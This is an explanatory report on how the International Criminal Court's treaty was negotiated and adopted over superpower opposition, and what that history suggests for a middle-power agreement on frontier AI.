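# The International Criminal Court as a treaty made against superpower opposition, and what it shows for an AI agreement

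## What is the International Criminal Court, and which powers stayed outside it?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent tribunal in The Hague that tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. A UN conference in Rome adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court*. The United States voted against it. The treaty took effect on 1 July 2002, after sixty states had ratified it, and the Court cannot try anyone for conduct before that date.

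The ICC tries individuals and cannot try states or companies. Article 25 of its treaty, reprinted in the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021), limits the Court to "natural persons", meaning human beings, and Article 26 excludes anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime. Under Article 27, the Court can try a president or a minister on the same terms as a militia leader. The ICC is not part of the UN, though newcomers often confuse it with the International Court of Justice, a UN body in the same city that settles disputes between states.

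### Four crimes, and the links a case needs

The ICC's public guide, *The crimes*, describes the four offences the Court can try. Genocide means killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, such as preventing births or taking away their children, with the intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture, enslavement or deportation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that carries out the policy of a state or organisation. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as torturing prisoners, deliberately attacking hospitals or using child soldiers. Aggression is the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty or independence of another. The Court's members agreed on a definition of aggression only in 2010, and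 its authority over the crime began in July 2018.

For genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, Article 12 requires that the accused be a national of a member state or that the conduct took place on a member state's territory. A non-party state (one that has not joined) can also accept the Court's authority over a particular crime by filing a declaration. The territorial rule has no exception for foreigners, so if an officer from a non-party state tortures prisoners on a member's soil, the Court can claim the power to try that officer. The United States disputes that claim. For the fourth crime, aggression, the members exempted the nationals and territory of non-party states unless the UN Security Council sends the situation to the Court. The treaty therefore contains roughly the kind of exemption Washington has wanted, but only for aggression.

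A case can start in three ways. A member state can refer a situation to the Prosecutor; the Prosecutor can open an investigation on their own initiative, with the judges' permission; or the Security Council can refer a situation, which gives the Court authority even where no member state is involved. The Council has done this for Darfur in Sudan and for Libya. It can also ask the Court to hold off for twelve months, and can renew the request. The United States, Russia and China are outside the Court, but each has a veto in the Council, so each can help send other countries' nationals to The Hague and block any Council referral aimed at its own.

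### Judges, Prosecutor and Assembly

The court has eighteen judges, split among pre-trial, trial and appeals divisions. Each judge serves a single nine-year term, and no two may come from the same state. The Prosecutor also serves a single nine-year term and runs a separate office that takes no instructions from governments or the judges. A Registry handles administration, including interpretation and security.

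The member states exercise their control through the Assembly of States Parties, where all of them sit. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) describes it as the Court's "management oversight and legislative body". The Assembly elects the judges by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, elects the Prosecutor by a majority of all members, approves the budget and adopts amendments to the treaty, but it does not decide cases. A state that stays out has no vote on any of this and cannot put its own citizens on the bench, because every judge must be a national of a member state.

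The Court is formally independent, but Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, described a leadership crisis after it ousted its own chief prosecutor.

### From investigation to sentence

The Prosecutor begins with a preliminary examination, considering whether there is enough evidence of crimes within the Court's authority, whether they are grave enough, whether national courts are already dealing with them, and whether an investigation would serve the interests of justice. A Prosecutor acting without a referral must then persuade the pre-trial judges that there is a reasonable basis to proceed. Unless the Security Council made the referral, the Prosecutor must also notify every member state and any other state that would normally have authority over the crimes. A state has one month to reply that it is investigating the matter itself.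 If it asks the Prosecutor to defer to its investigation, the Prosecutor must do so unless the judges rule otherwise.

During the investigation, the Prosecutor must collect evidence that helps the suspect as well as evidence against them. Once there is a suspect, the Prosecutor asks the pre-trial judges for an arrest warrant, or for a summons if the suspect seems likely to come voluntarily. After the suspect's first appearance, the judges hold a hearing on the charges and decide, usually within 60 days, whether the evidence justifies a trial. Three different judges hear the trial, and the Prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The maximum sentence is 30 years, or life in exceptional cases. Either side can appeal to a panel of five judges. A convicted person serves the sentence in a prison in a member state that has agreed to take them.

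The Court has no police, so it relies on states to arrest suspects and transfer them to The Hague, freeze their assets and enforce sentences. Member states have a legal duty to cooperate; other states may help if they choose. Because Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial, a suspect who stays at home under a friendly government can delay a trial indefinitely. An arrest warrant still obliges every member state to arrest the suspect on its territory, but much of the Court's record depends on whether members comply.

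### Why national courts come first

Even when a suspect is within reach, the Court may have to leave the case alone, because the treaty's drafters meant it to step in only when national courts fail. Under Article 17's rule of complementarity, a case is inadmissible if a state with authority over it is investigating or prosecuting, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The drafters deliberately departed from the model of the UN tribunals of the 1990s for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which could take cases away from national courts.

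A state counts as unwilling if its proceedings serve to shield the suspect, drag on without justification, or lack independence or impartiality in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. It counts as unable if its court system has collapsed, or is so far from functioning that the state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence. Some members have written the priority of national courts into their own law. When Australia ratified in 2002, it declared that it would not surrender anyone to the Court until it had a full opportunity to investigate or prosecute. Its law requires a certificate from the Attorney-General before any arrest or surrender.

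Article 17 also protects non-members, because it covers any state with jurisdiction over the case. The United States or Russia could therefore keep one of its own soldiers out of The Hague by investigating the alleged crime honestly at home. This is a considerable concession to states outside the Court. The drawback for them is that the Court's judges decide whether the investigation was honest.

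### Signing, ratifying and staying out

A state usually joins a treaty of this kind in two steps. Its representative first signs the text, which signals support and commits the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. To become a member, the state must then ratify the treaty, normally after its parliament approves, and deposit a formal document with the UN. The two steps can be decades apart. Ukraine signed in January 2000 and ratified in October 2024, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. A state that never signed can join in one step by acceding, as Japan did in 2007.

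Russia, the United States and Israel signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it. The UN Secretary-General's official list, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, shows that Russia signed in September 2000 and the other two on 31 December 2000, the last day for signatures. All three later told the UN that they did not intend to ratify. China and India never signed.

The treaty means very little for these five as states. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. (The United States has not ratified this convention either, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.) China therefore doesn't have to fund the Court, give it documents or arrest people for it. Lawyers have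 argued since 1998 about whether the rule also protects Chinese or American citizens who act on a member's territory.

The Court had 125 member states when its Assembly of States Parties opened its annual meeting on 30 November 2026, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). The Assembly's *Rome Statute and other agreements* gives the same figure. The members include France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa.

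That number will probably fall. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* reported that Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Venezuela and Chad moved to leave in the summer of 2026. A withdrawal takes effect one year after the state notifies the UN, so membership would drop to 120 during 2027 if all five leave and no state joins. American sanctions on the whole Court also overshadowed the meeting. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) dates them to 9 October 2026, and van den Berg expected them to take effect on 7 April 2027.

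The Court's membership count somewhat overstates its reach. The five most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan) are all outside it, as are all the nuclear-armed states except France and the United Kingdom, seven of nine. Most of the world's governments have joined, but most of those with the largest armed forces, whose membership would be most useful to a war crimes court, have not.

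### Where the AI developers are

AI capability is similarly concentrated, but in even fewer countries. Nearly all frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI models, work in the United States or China. The Brookings report *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count by South Korea's science ministry, based on a list of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI. The United States produced 59 such models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Not every notable model is a frontier model, and Brookings judges the Korean ones to be below the best American and Chinese systems, so the count probably understates how concentrated the frontier is.

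The United States also has far more private AI investment than China, at nearly $286 billion in 2025 against a reported $12.4 billion, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of what the state directs. Five American companies will probably make more than $700 billion in capital investments between them in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme of AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres, aims at about €30 billion in public and private money.

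Diplomats call the states in the second rank middle powers: countries with real diplomatic or economic weight that are not superpowers, such as Canada, Germany or Japan. They have some leverage, because companies in Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs, and large US technology firms have already changed their behavior to keep access to the European market. But a middle power has little direct control over a frontier developer, while the developer's home government can have a great deal. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

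Suppose a group of middle powers wrote a treaty on advanced AI and neither the United States nor China joined. Most of the companies that mattered would be outside developers, meaning frontier developers based in a state that has not joined the agreement. If the members regulated only the few developers they have at home, the treaty would not cover most frontier models. To cover more, they would have to claim authority over outside developers based on what those companies do, or cause, on members' territory. The states that wrote the Rome Statute made the same kind of claim over soldiers and officials in 1998.

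## How did a coalition of smaller states get the treaty adopted?

Governments had talked about a permanent criminal court since the end of the First World War. A 1937 convention to create one received no ratifications, and a 1951 UN draft stalled during the Cold War. *Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century*, a 2001 lecture by Philippe Kirsch and Valerie Oosterveld, gives three reasons for the long delay. The major powers could not agree on a definition of aggression, which many people assumed the court would try. They did not trust one another enough to give up any sovereignty. And they were behind so many of the period's wars that a court trying crimes from those wars would in effect have been trying the powers themselves. Kirsch chaired the Rome negotiations and Oosterveld served in the Canadian delegation, so both had a stake in the story they tell, as do most others who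 have described the talks in detail.

### A draft with 1,400 brackets

Trinidad and Tobago reopened the question of an international criminal court at the UN in 1989, because it wanted a court for drug traffickers. The General Assembly passed the matter to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, and in 1992 asked it to draft a treaty. Meanwhile, the Security Council created the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and Rwanda (1994). Negotiators now had a working model of an international criminal court. They also had a grievance, because the Council decided which wars got a tribunal and the major powers' own nationals were largely safe from prosecution.

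The Commission finished its draft in 1994. Its court would have tried genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity, aggression and certain offences under other treaties, including drug trafficking and torture. The court would also have depended heavily on the Security Council. *Canada's Court?* (Damstra, 2015), a master's thesis based mainly on interviews with Canadian delegates, quotes the draft's Article 23, which barred anyone from starting a prosecution over a situation the Council was treating as a threat to peace, unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could have blocked such a case by vetoing the Council's permission.

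Many governments liked the draft but did not feel ready for a treaty conference. A committee discussed the draft in 1995, and a Preparatory Committee then met six times between March 1996 and April 1998. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they had not agreed on, often listing several alternatives. The text they sent to Rome had about 1,400 bracketed passages.

Complementarity, the principle that governs when the court defers to national courts, was the only major issue close to settled before the Rome conference. John Holmes, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the talks on it, refused to allow brackets around disputed text. He kept control of the wording, handed out a clean text every day and sent the hard points to small groups. A few delegations still objected, so he noted in a footnote that the proposal was not fully agreed. The conference made only minor changes to the article.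 The near-final article made the other talks easier, because Canadian delegates could tell nervous governments that their own courts would have the first claim on any case.

### The Like-Minded Group

The Like-Minded Group grew up around the Preparatory Committee as a set of self-described friends of the Court, with Canada in the chair. At first it dealt with process. Canada pressed it to agree on substance as well and to plan its tactics together, and the members settled on four "cornerstones":

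- The Court should have automatic authority over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, including war crimes in civil wars, so that no state could join and then pick its cases.
- The Prosecutor should be able to open a case without waiting for a state or the Security Council.
- Member states should have a duty to cooperate fully.
- The Court itself should have the last word on whether it could take a case.

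The group also rejected the Commission's Article 23, because a prosecutor who needed the Council's permission would not be independent.

By the end of the Rome conference, the coalition's membership list had 63 states. They included Germany, Italy, Spain, the Nordic countries, much of central Europe, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Argentina, Chile, South Africa, Senegal, Egypt and Jordan, as well as very small states such as Samoa and Liechtenstein. Some members had recently suffered the crimes that the treaty described. The United Kingdom joined after Tony Blair's election and was the only permanent member of the Security Council in the group. France, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and India stayed out.

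The group was loosely organised. It had no spokesperson, made no proposals in its own name and left its members free to disagree on anything outside the cornerstones. A campaigner who followed the talks told Damstra that membership was fluid and that nobody kept a scorecard. This looseness probably helped the group recruit members, since a government could sign up for a strong Court without taking a group line on the death penalty or nuclear weapons. It also kept the group from looking like a Western bloc.

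Much of the group's influence came from how the work was divided. *The Birth of the International Criminal Court* (Kirsch and Holmes, 1998) lists the people who coordinated the negotiations on each part of the treaty. A Jordanian took genocide and crimes against humanity, a Dutch delegate war crimes, a Finn jurisdiction, a Chilean the role of the Security Council, a delegate from Lesotho cooperation with the Court, and a Samoan the final clauses. Eleven of the fifteen countries listed were members of the group. The others were Brazil, India, Tanzania and the United States, which handled the part on enforcement. Coordinators led the drafting, chose whom to invite to closed-door talks, and judged when there was enough agreement to move on, which gave a state like Samoa much more influence than its one vote in 160.

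### What the NGOs supplied

Human rights groups organised almost as early as the governments did. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), formed soon after the Commission published its 1994 draft, and by 2001 it had about a thousand members. Welch and Watkins, in *Extending Enforcement*, credit the treaty to cooperation between this network and a group of mostly small states.

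The small states needed information most. The conference held many meetings at once, over lunch, in the evenings and sometimes through most of the night, and only the largest delegations could follow them all. The Coalition assigned a team to each part of the negotiations and printed daily reports on what happened. One of its Canadian organisers thought this left it better informed than almost any government at the conference. NGO lawyers also wrote papers on the state of the law, which non-specialist delegates used freely. *Terra Viva*, an independent daily newspaper published by a news agency and an NGO, reported on who was blocking what.

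Canada's delegation included two people from NGOs, Oosterveld and the Winnipeg lawyer David Matas. During breaks in closed meetings, they sometimes told NGO colleagues outside how the talks stood so that those colleagues could lobby the holdouts before the meeting resumed. Canada also paid for six NGO representatives to attend and gave $125,000 to help the least developed countries take part.

The partnership between the Like-Minded Group and the NGOs had limits. In *Negotiating for an International Criminal Court* (Bedont and Matas, 1998), Matas complained that the Group met the NGOs only twice during the conference, both times briefly, and never let them into its strategy discussions. Bedont, who had lobbied with the NGOs, recalled that on the last day she could only watch. NGO pressure did a lot to get ideas into the draft and keep small delegations involved in the negotiations, but it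 had little influence on the final bargain.

### Three weeks of deadlock, then the Bureau's papers

The conference opened on 15 June 1998 with about 160 states, which would negotiate the text in the Committee of the Whole. Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands, who had chaired the Preparatory Committee, was due to chair the Committee of the Whole too, but in May doctors diagnosed him with cancer. Bos and the core of the Like-Minded Group nominated Kirsch to replace him, and Holmes won over some non-Western states that objected. Canada then handed the group's chair to Australia so that nobody could accuse Kirsch of favouring the group. He remained the formal head of the Canadian delegation and consulted it at the hotel at night, but when he presided, he made sure that another Canadian was sitting in Canada's seat.

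The negotiations made very little progress for three weeks. Delegations read out well-known positions in public and repeated them to Kirsch in private. On 3 July, IPS's *Statute Mired in Political Minefield* (1998) reported that more than 1,000 bracketed items remained in the text and that there was talk of a second conference. The United States and several other governments wanted to adjourn and resume later, as did many NGOs, which feared that the treaty was becoming too weak. Kirsch and Holmes attributed the deadlock to the links between the issues, because nobody wanted to concede on one without knowing what the whole package would look like.

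Kirsch's solution was to have the Committee's Bureau write the package for the delegations in stages. The Bureau's five officers came from Canada, Argentina, Romania, Lesotho and Japan. On Sunday 5 July, Kirsch invited 28 delegations to the Canadian embassy to look for compromises. The next day the Bureau drew up a discussion paper on the hardest part of the treaty, which covered the crimes the Court could try and when it could act. The paper gave a short list of options on each point. The delegations debated it for two days while Kirsch met them separately to find out what they could accept. A second paper with fewer options followed on 10 July.

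Kirsch drew up the short list of options, which gave him considerable power over the result. He left out Germany's proposal for universal jurisdiction, meaning authority over these crimes wherever they happen, and kept an American proposal that would have protected the nationals of states that did not join the treaty. Bedont counted 23 states that supported the German option in the debate and four that supported the American one.

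On 14 July several of the main questions were still open, and the Committee was due to finish the next day. Kirsch dropped the usual UN practice of negotiating over a bracketed text, and the Bureau spent the next two days writing a complete treaty to be accepted or rejected as a whole. Darryl Robinson, a Canadian lawyer who helped, told Damstra that the majority was overwhelmingly with the Like-Minded Group, but that the Bureau kept asking what might bring in France, Russia and the United States. France got a clause allowing a new member to opt out of the Court's authority over war crimes for seven years. Kirsch and Holmes (1999) write in *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court* that the idea of a temporary opt-out came out of talks that Japan's chief delegate, Hisashi Owada, ran on his own initiative.

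The Bureau gave up on reaching agreement with the United States. Holmes recalled that the Americans wanted to be exempt from the Court, which he thought would have destroyed it, and that "after consulting the Minister, we agreed that the USA would not be accommodated." The minister was Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister. The admission is awkward because the chair's office was supposed to be neutral, and it suggests that Canada had more say over the final text than the formal arrangements allowed.

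### How the rules helped on the last day

Delegations received the package, which had no brackets or options, in the early hours of 17 July, the day the conference was due to end. Its adoption now depended on the rules of procedure, which are reprinted in the United Nations' *Diplomatic Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Establishment of an International Criminal Court* (2002). Rule 34 required states to make their best efforts to reach general agreement, but allowed a vote if those efforts failed. Under Rule 36, the treaty as a whole needed the support of two thirds of the states voting yes or no, and of a majority of all the states taking part. With about 160 states in Rome, that majority meant at least 81 yes votes.

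No state had a veto under these rules. China's vote counted for as much as Samoa's, and opponents would have needed 61 no votes to defeat 120 yes votes. The Like-Minded Group could not pass the treaty alone, because its 63 members were 18 votes short of the minimum. This is one reason the Bureau worked so hard to persuade states outside the group.

Amendments were the greater danger. India wanted the treaty to make the use of weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, a war crime and to give the Security Council a smaller role. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the large group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, agreed with India on both points. If the nuclear amendment had passed, the nuclear powers would very likely have abandoned the package.

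Norway moved that the Committee take no action on the Indian proposal. Under Rule 25, any delegate could move to adjourn debate. Two speakers could support the motion and two could oppose it, and then states had to vote immediately. Chile and Malawi spoke in support. The motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conference on International Criminal Court Rejects Indian Amendment on WMD Dimension* (1998). A government that disliked nuclear weapons could vote for the motion without endorsing them, and non-aligned states did so in large numbers because they thought the amendments would make the treaty fail.

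The United States then tried to restrict the Court's jurisdiction, but a second no-action motion blocked that attempt too (United Nations press release, 1998). The motion again passed by an overwhelming margin, and China was the only other permanent member of the Security Council to side with the United States. The Like-Minded Group opposed every change to the package, including changes its own members would have preferred, because one successful amendment would have invited others.

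### An unrecorded vote

The Committee sent the treaty to the full conference without voting on it. A few hours before the conference ended, Axworthy called the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, to tell her that the package had strong support. By his account, she replied that it would fail, according to her own reports.

In the final session, David Scheffer, the head of the American delegation, asked for a vote on the treaty as a whole. According to the official United Nations summary, he did not ask for a recorded vote. The conference voted by machine, which gave only totals unless a delegation requested a record. The treaty was adopted by 120 votes to seven, with 21 abstentions. Stanley Center's *The New Court* (1998), a radio programme made in Rome, puts the start of the applause at 10:49 p.m.

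Because the vote was unrecorded, there is no official list of how each state voted, and NGO members ran around the floor trying to make one. Kirsch and Oosterveld say that three states publicly declared their no votes: China, Israel and the United States. Scharf (1998), in *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court*, names the other four as Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen. Welch and Watkins think Algeria more likely than Yemen, and Disarmament Diplomacy counted India among the seven. Damstra cites the legal scholar William Schabas as saying that Iran later admitted voting no. These lists cannot all be right, and beyond the three declared votes they are partly guesswork. According to Bedont, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted yes. If Washington hoped that an unrecorded vote would let uneasy allies side with it in secret, it gained almost nothing.

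### Why it worked

The end of the Cold War explains why serious talks could begin. The 1951 draft was shelved for decades, while the 1994 draft reached a treaty conference in four years, with two working tribunals to learn from. But the same conditions would also have suited the court Washington preferred, which would have taken its cases from the Security Council, so they don't explain which kind of court was adopted.

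Axworthy's explanation was "soft power", meaning the ability to get others to want what you want. This fits the years of the Preparatory Committee better than the Rome conference. By July 1998 most states already agreed with the cornerstones, the United States and China were not going to be persuaded, and France gave its support after it got its opt-out. Matas, who had seen the diplomacy as a member of the Canadian delegation, thought the coalition had won by neither persuasion nor coercion.

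The organisation of the Like-Minded Group was more important. It produced a majority that crossed regional lines, put its members in charge of most of the drafting and kept them together on the last day. The best evidence is the vote on India's amendment, when many states set aside a position they held in order to save the treaty. But the group would have achieved much less under a consensus rule, because the United States could have held out indefinitely. The voting rules allowed a large majority to adopt the treaty.

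Kirsch's chairing mattered most for the timing. More than 1,000 brackets remained after three weeks, so a chair who waited for agreement would probably have ended up with a second conference, giving opponents months to lobby individual governments. But the speed had a downside. That October, China's delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee that time pressure had left the text "riddled with deficiencies", while Italy's called the compromises satisfactory (United Nations 1998). The evidence probably overstates Canada's role somewhat, since so much of it comes from Canadians, but the Bureau's papers and their dates are on the public record.

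Matas argued that the coalition had been too timid. The treaty passed by 120 votes to seven, so he thought the coalition could have made fewer concessions, lost some votes and still passed a stronger treaty. The vote count supports this, since there were 39 yes votes to spare. He also thought it would be easier to win over reluctant states to a strong court later than to strengthen a weak one. But a court also needs states to join it. France later ratified, which gave the Court a second permanent member of the Security Council alongside the United Kingdom. The concessions to Russia secured a yes vote and a signature, but Russia never ratified.

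### Sixty ratifications

The treaty still needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, told the Stanley Center's programme that he would have liked a lower number and expected ratification to take years. But the 60 could be any states, so a great power could not delay the Court by staying out, and the Like-Minded Group had enough members to reach the number by itself.

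Within weeks of the vote, the United States began urging other countries not to ratify the treaty. But it kept attending the Preparatory Commission, a new body chaired by Kirsch that worked out the detailed definitions of the crimes and the Court's rules of procedure. Canada wrote its own implementing law partly as a model for other countries and paid for a team to help them. Under Article 126, the treaty would take effect on the first day of the month after the 60th day following the sixtieth ratification. It took effect on 1 July 2002, just under four years after the vote in Rome.

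## What did the United States, China and Russia object to, and what were they offered?

The United States wanted a permanent criminal court for several years before it voted against this one. The first Bush administration had been sceptical, but in October 1993 Bill Clinton's officials announced "a fresh look" at the project, and Clinton later endorsed the idea. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation in Rome, wrote in *The United States and the International Criminal Court* (1999) that the only question since 1995 had been what kind of court it should be. *The Case For Supporting the International Criminal Court* (2018) describes Congress on the eve of the conference as also in favour, provided the treaty contained the right protections.

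The United States wanted a court that relied on the Security Council, where it has a veto. *Clinton Administration, 1992–2000* (Jorgensen, 2019) describes the argument inside the government over how much protection the veto gave. The Justice Department wanted the Council to be the only source of cases. The Pentagon thought even this was too risky and also wanted the Court to need the consent of the accused's own government. One of its representatives told Scheffer that 200,000 American troops in 40 countries "had to mean something in the negotiations". Scheffer thought the Pentagon's position made little sense, because it demanded immunity for American forces and denied it to everyone else's. The departments compromised on a narrower demand, that the Court should need the consent of the accused's government only if it had not joined the treaty.

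### Scheffer's case

Scheffer defended the no vote before the Senate six days after the conference ended. In his *Opening Statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (1998), he objected mainly that the Court could try American soldiers for acts on a member's territory even if the United States never joined. He argued that if this was lawful, two governments could set up a court and claim authority over everyone in the world, and ratification would mean nothing. He accepted jurisdiction over the nationals of a non-party state only if the Security Council decided on it under the UN Charter.

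He said that American troops who joined a peacekeeping mission or intervened to stop a massacre would be exposed to prosecution, and that governments might become less willing to send them. Richard Goldstone, a former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals, retorted that Washington seemed to think peacekeepers had to commit war crimes. Joe Stork of Human Rights Watch, writing for the Middle East research group MERIP (1998), pointed out that the Court would not deal with isolated offences, and that complementarity would keep it from taking other cases as long as the American authorities investigated them honestly.

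Scheffer also objected to the Prosecutor's power to open a case without a referral. He expected a flood of complaints that would waste the Court's resources and draw it into political disputes. He disliked the treaty's ban on reservations, which are statements that let a state join a treaty but exclude parts of it. He also disliked a last-day resolution that envisaged adding terrorism and drug crimes later.

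His strongest point was that most atrocities happen inside one country, and a government that massacres its own people can avoid the Court by not joining, unless the Council refers the case. Foreign peacekeepers sent to a member state would have no such protection. He was right, and this is a serious weakness in the treaty. But the American amendment would not have fixed it, because it would have protected the peacekeepers without making the government any easier to prosecute. South Korea had proposed a rule that would have reached more of these governments, by letting the Court act if the state holding the suspect, or the victim's home state, was a member, but the United States wanted fewer grounds for jurisdiction.

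### What China wanted

China also came to Rome as a declared supporter of the Court. Its envoy, Wang Guangya, told the conference that Beijing "stands for the establishment of the ICC", according to IPS's *Children's Supporters Clash with China on ICC* (1998), but he insisted that the Court should have the consent of the states it was investigating.

China's delegate Liu Daqun gave the fullest account of his government's objections in a speech on the last night, summarised in the United Nations' *Acta resumida de la novena sesión plenaria* (1999). Liu argued that the Court could try a state's citizens without that state's consent, because under Article 12 it is enough that the state where the crime occurred is a member. He said this imposed an obligation on states outside the treaty, and he called it universal jurisdiction. Scheffer used the same term in that session, but told the Senate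 the following week that his delegation had defeated universal jurisdiction. His later description is accurate, because the links that Article 12 requires still limit the Court's reach.

Up to this point China and the United States largely agreed. But Liu also objected to the Court having any authority over civil wars, and he said the definitions of war crimes and crimes against humanity went further than traditional law. The United States wanted civil wars included, and Scheffer listed their inclusion among his delegation's successes. Excluding civil wars to satisfy China would have removed something the Americans valued from the treaty.

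Liu compared the Prosecutor's power to start cases to a right to judge a state's conduct, and did not think approval by the pre-trial judges was enough of a check. China was worried about political abuse of the Court, according to a policy brief from FICHL, a forum on international criminal law. Wang also objected to complementarity when he explained the vote in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that July. The Court would decide whether a country's own trials were genuine, which in his view placed the Court above the state.

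China's demands would therefore have removed three of the Like-Minded Group's four cornerstones, all but the duty to cooperate, so no small concession could have satisfied China. Liu also said that a convention adopted by vote never wins universal participation, and the Court still lacks it.

China later softened its tone, though it has still not joined the Court. *China and the International Criminal Court* (2003), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expressed regret about the no vote and did not rule out joining "at an appropriate time", depending on how the Court performed.

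### Russia's yes, and its change of mind

Jorgensen writes that France and Russia approved the treaty after winning late concessions. Accounts of the Rome conference often group Russia with the opponents, partly because the five permanent members of the Security Council worked together for much of the negotiations. The United Kingdom was the first to leave this loose coalition.

Russia's statements support Bedont's report that it voted yes. According to the United Nations account of the day, its delegate told the final session that Russia had "been able to support" the package. His only regret about the procedure was that the treaty had gone to a vote. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (1998) records eight reasons for this support, which another Russian delegate, Leonid Skotnikov, gave the General Assembly's legal committee in October 1998.

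Skotnikov first praised the Security Council's power to start or suspend the Court's work. He also praised the priority given to national courts, the protection of national security information, and definitions with thresholds high enough to exclude isolated crimes. He said the admissibility rules and the judges' oversight of the Prosecutor were stable guarantees against political manipulation. Scheffer had found many of the same clauses inadequate.

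Russia signed the treaty in September 2000 but never ratified it. On 16 November 2016 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to notify the UN that Russia would not become a member, and it did so. By then the Court was examining wars in which Russia had fought. In January 2016 the judges had allowed the Prosecutor to investigate the 2008 war in Georgia, a member state. On 14 November, two days before Putin's order, the Prosecutor's office published a report that treated Russia's seizure of Crimea as an international armed conflict with Ukraine and its control of the peninsula as an occupation. Ukraine had not yet joined the Court but had accepted its authority by declaration. Russia's foreign ministry said the Court had failed to become a truly independent tribunal and called its work one-sided.

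Russia's Security Council veto did not protect it, because the Council had not referred either situation to the Court. To stop the Prosecutor, Russia would have needed a Council resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could have vetoed. Renouncing its signature did not help Russia much either. That ended its duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but the Court's claim to jurisdiction over Russians' actions on other states' territory had never depended on the signature.

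### What the package conceded

Most of the concessions that reassured Russia in 1998 were also meant for the United States. Scheffer gave the Senate a list of fourteen objectives his delegation had achieved, including strict qualifications for judges and funding by the member states. The table compares the main concessions with what the United States had asked for.

| Issue | What the package contained | What the United States had wanted |
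|---|---|---|
| Security Council (Article 16) | The Council can halt a case for 12 months and renew the halt | Control over which cases begin, and no time limit on a halt |
| Complementarity (Articles 17 to 19) | National courts come first, and states get notice and can challenge a case | The same principle, with stronger protection |
| Prosecutor (Article 15) | Pre-trial judges must approve an investigation that nobody has referred | No power to act without a referral |
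| Thresholds for the crimes (Articles 7 to 9) | A focus on large-scale or planned crimes, with written elements for each offence | Precise definitions and written elements |
| Opt-out (Article 124) | A new member can exclude war crimes for seven years | Ten years, covering crimes against humanity as well |
| Nationals of non-party states (Article 12) | No exemption for crimes on a member's territory | Exemption unless their government consents or the Council refers the case |

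Article 16 came from a Singaporean proposal that reversed the effect of the veto in the 1994 draft. The Court can now proceed unless the Council votes to stop it, and any permanent member can veto a decision to stop it. Britain had backed Singapore's idea before the conference. Scheffer counted the Council's power to halt a case as an American success, but he told the final session that the 12-month limit was unwise and legally doubtful because a treaty conference should not restrict the Council.

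The threshold for war crimes was less strict than it sounded. The treaty gives the Court authority "in particular" over war crimes committed as part of a plan or on a large scale, which leaves room for smaller cases. Turkey wanted a firm limit and did not get it. Crimes against humanity do have a real threshold, since they require a widespread or systematic attack. The written elements, which spell out what a prosecutor must prove for each offence, came from an American proposal of March 1998, according to *The Rome Conference on an International Criminal Court*.

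Scheffer complained, correctly, that the opt-out clause would let a government planning war crimes join and exclude them from the court's jurisdiction for seven years, while a state that stayed out would have no such protection for its soldiers abroad. But the clause also gave a government worried about prosecution a reason to join, since only members could use it.

The conference refused one demand outright, an exemption for nationals of non-party states. On 9 July Scheffer had warned that the United States would "actively oppose this Court" without it (Human Rights Watch, 1998). An American official had earlier told Stork that the demand for state consent was "our nuclear bomb" in the talks. The conference still blocked the exemption on the last day, passing a no-action motion by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions.

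### Could a different treaty have brought the United States in?

The Senate is the strongest reason to think that the United States would have stayed out anyway. Ratification needs two thirds of voting senators, and in March 1998 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the treaty would be "dead-on-arrival" unless it contained "a clear U.S. veto". Scheffer concluded that Helms simply wanted to kill the Court. Senator Rod Grams, who chaired the hearing at which Scheffer testified, called the Court a monster that "we need to slay". The exemption for non-party states would not have satisfied either senator.

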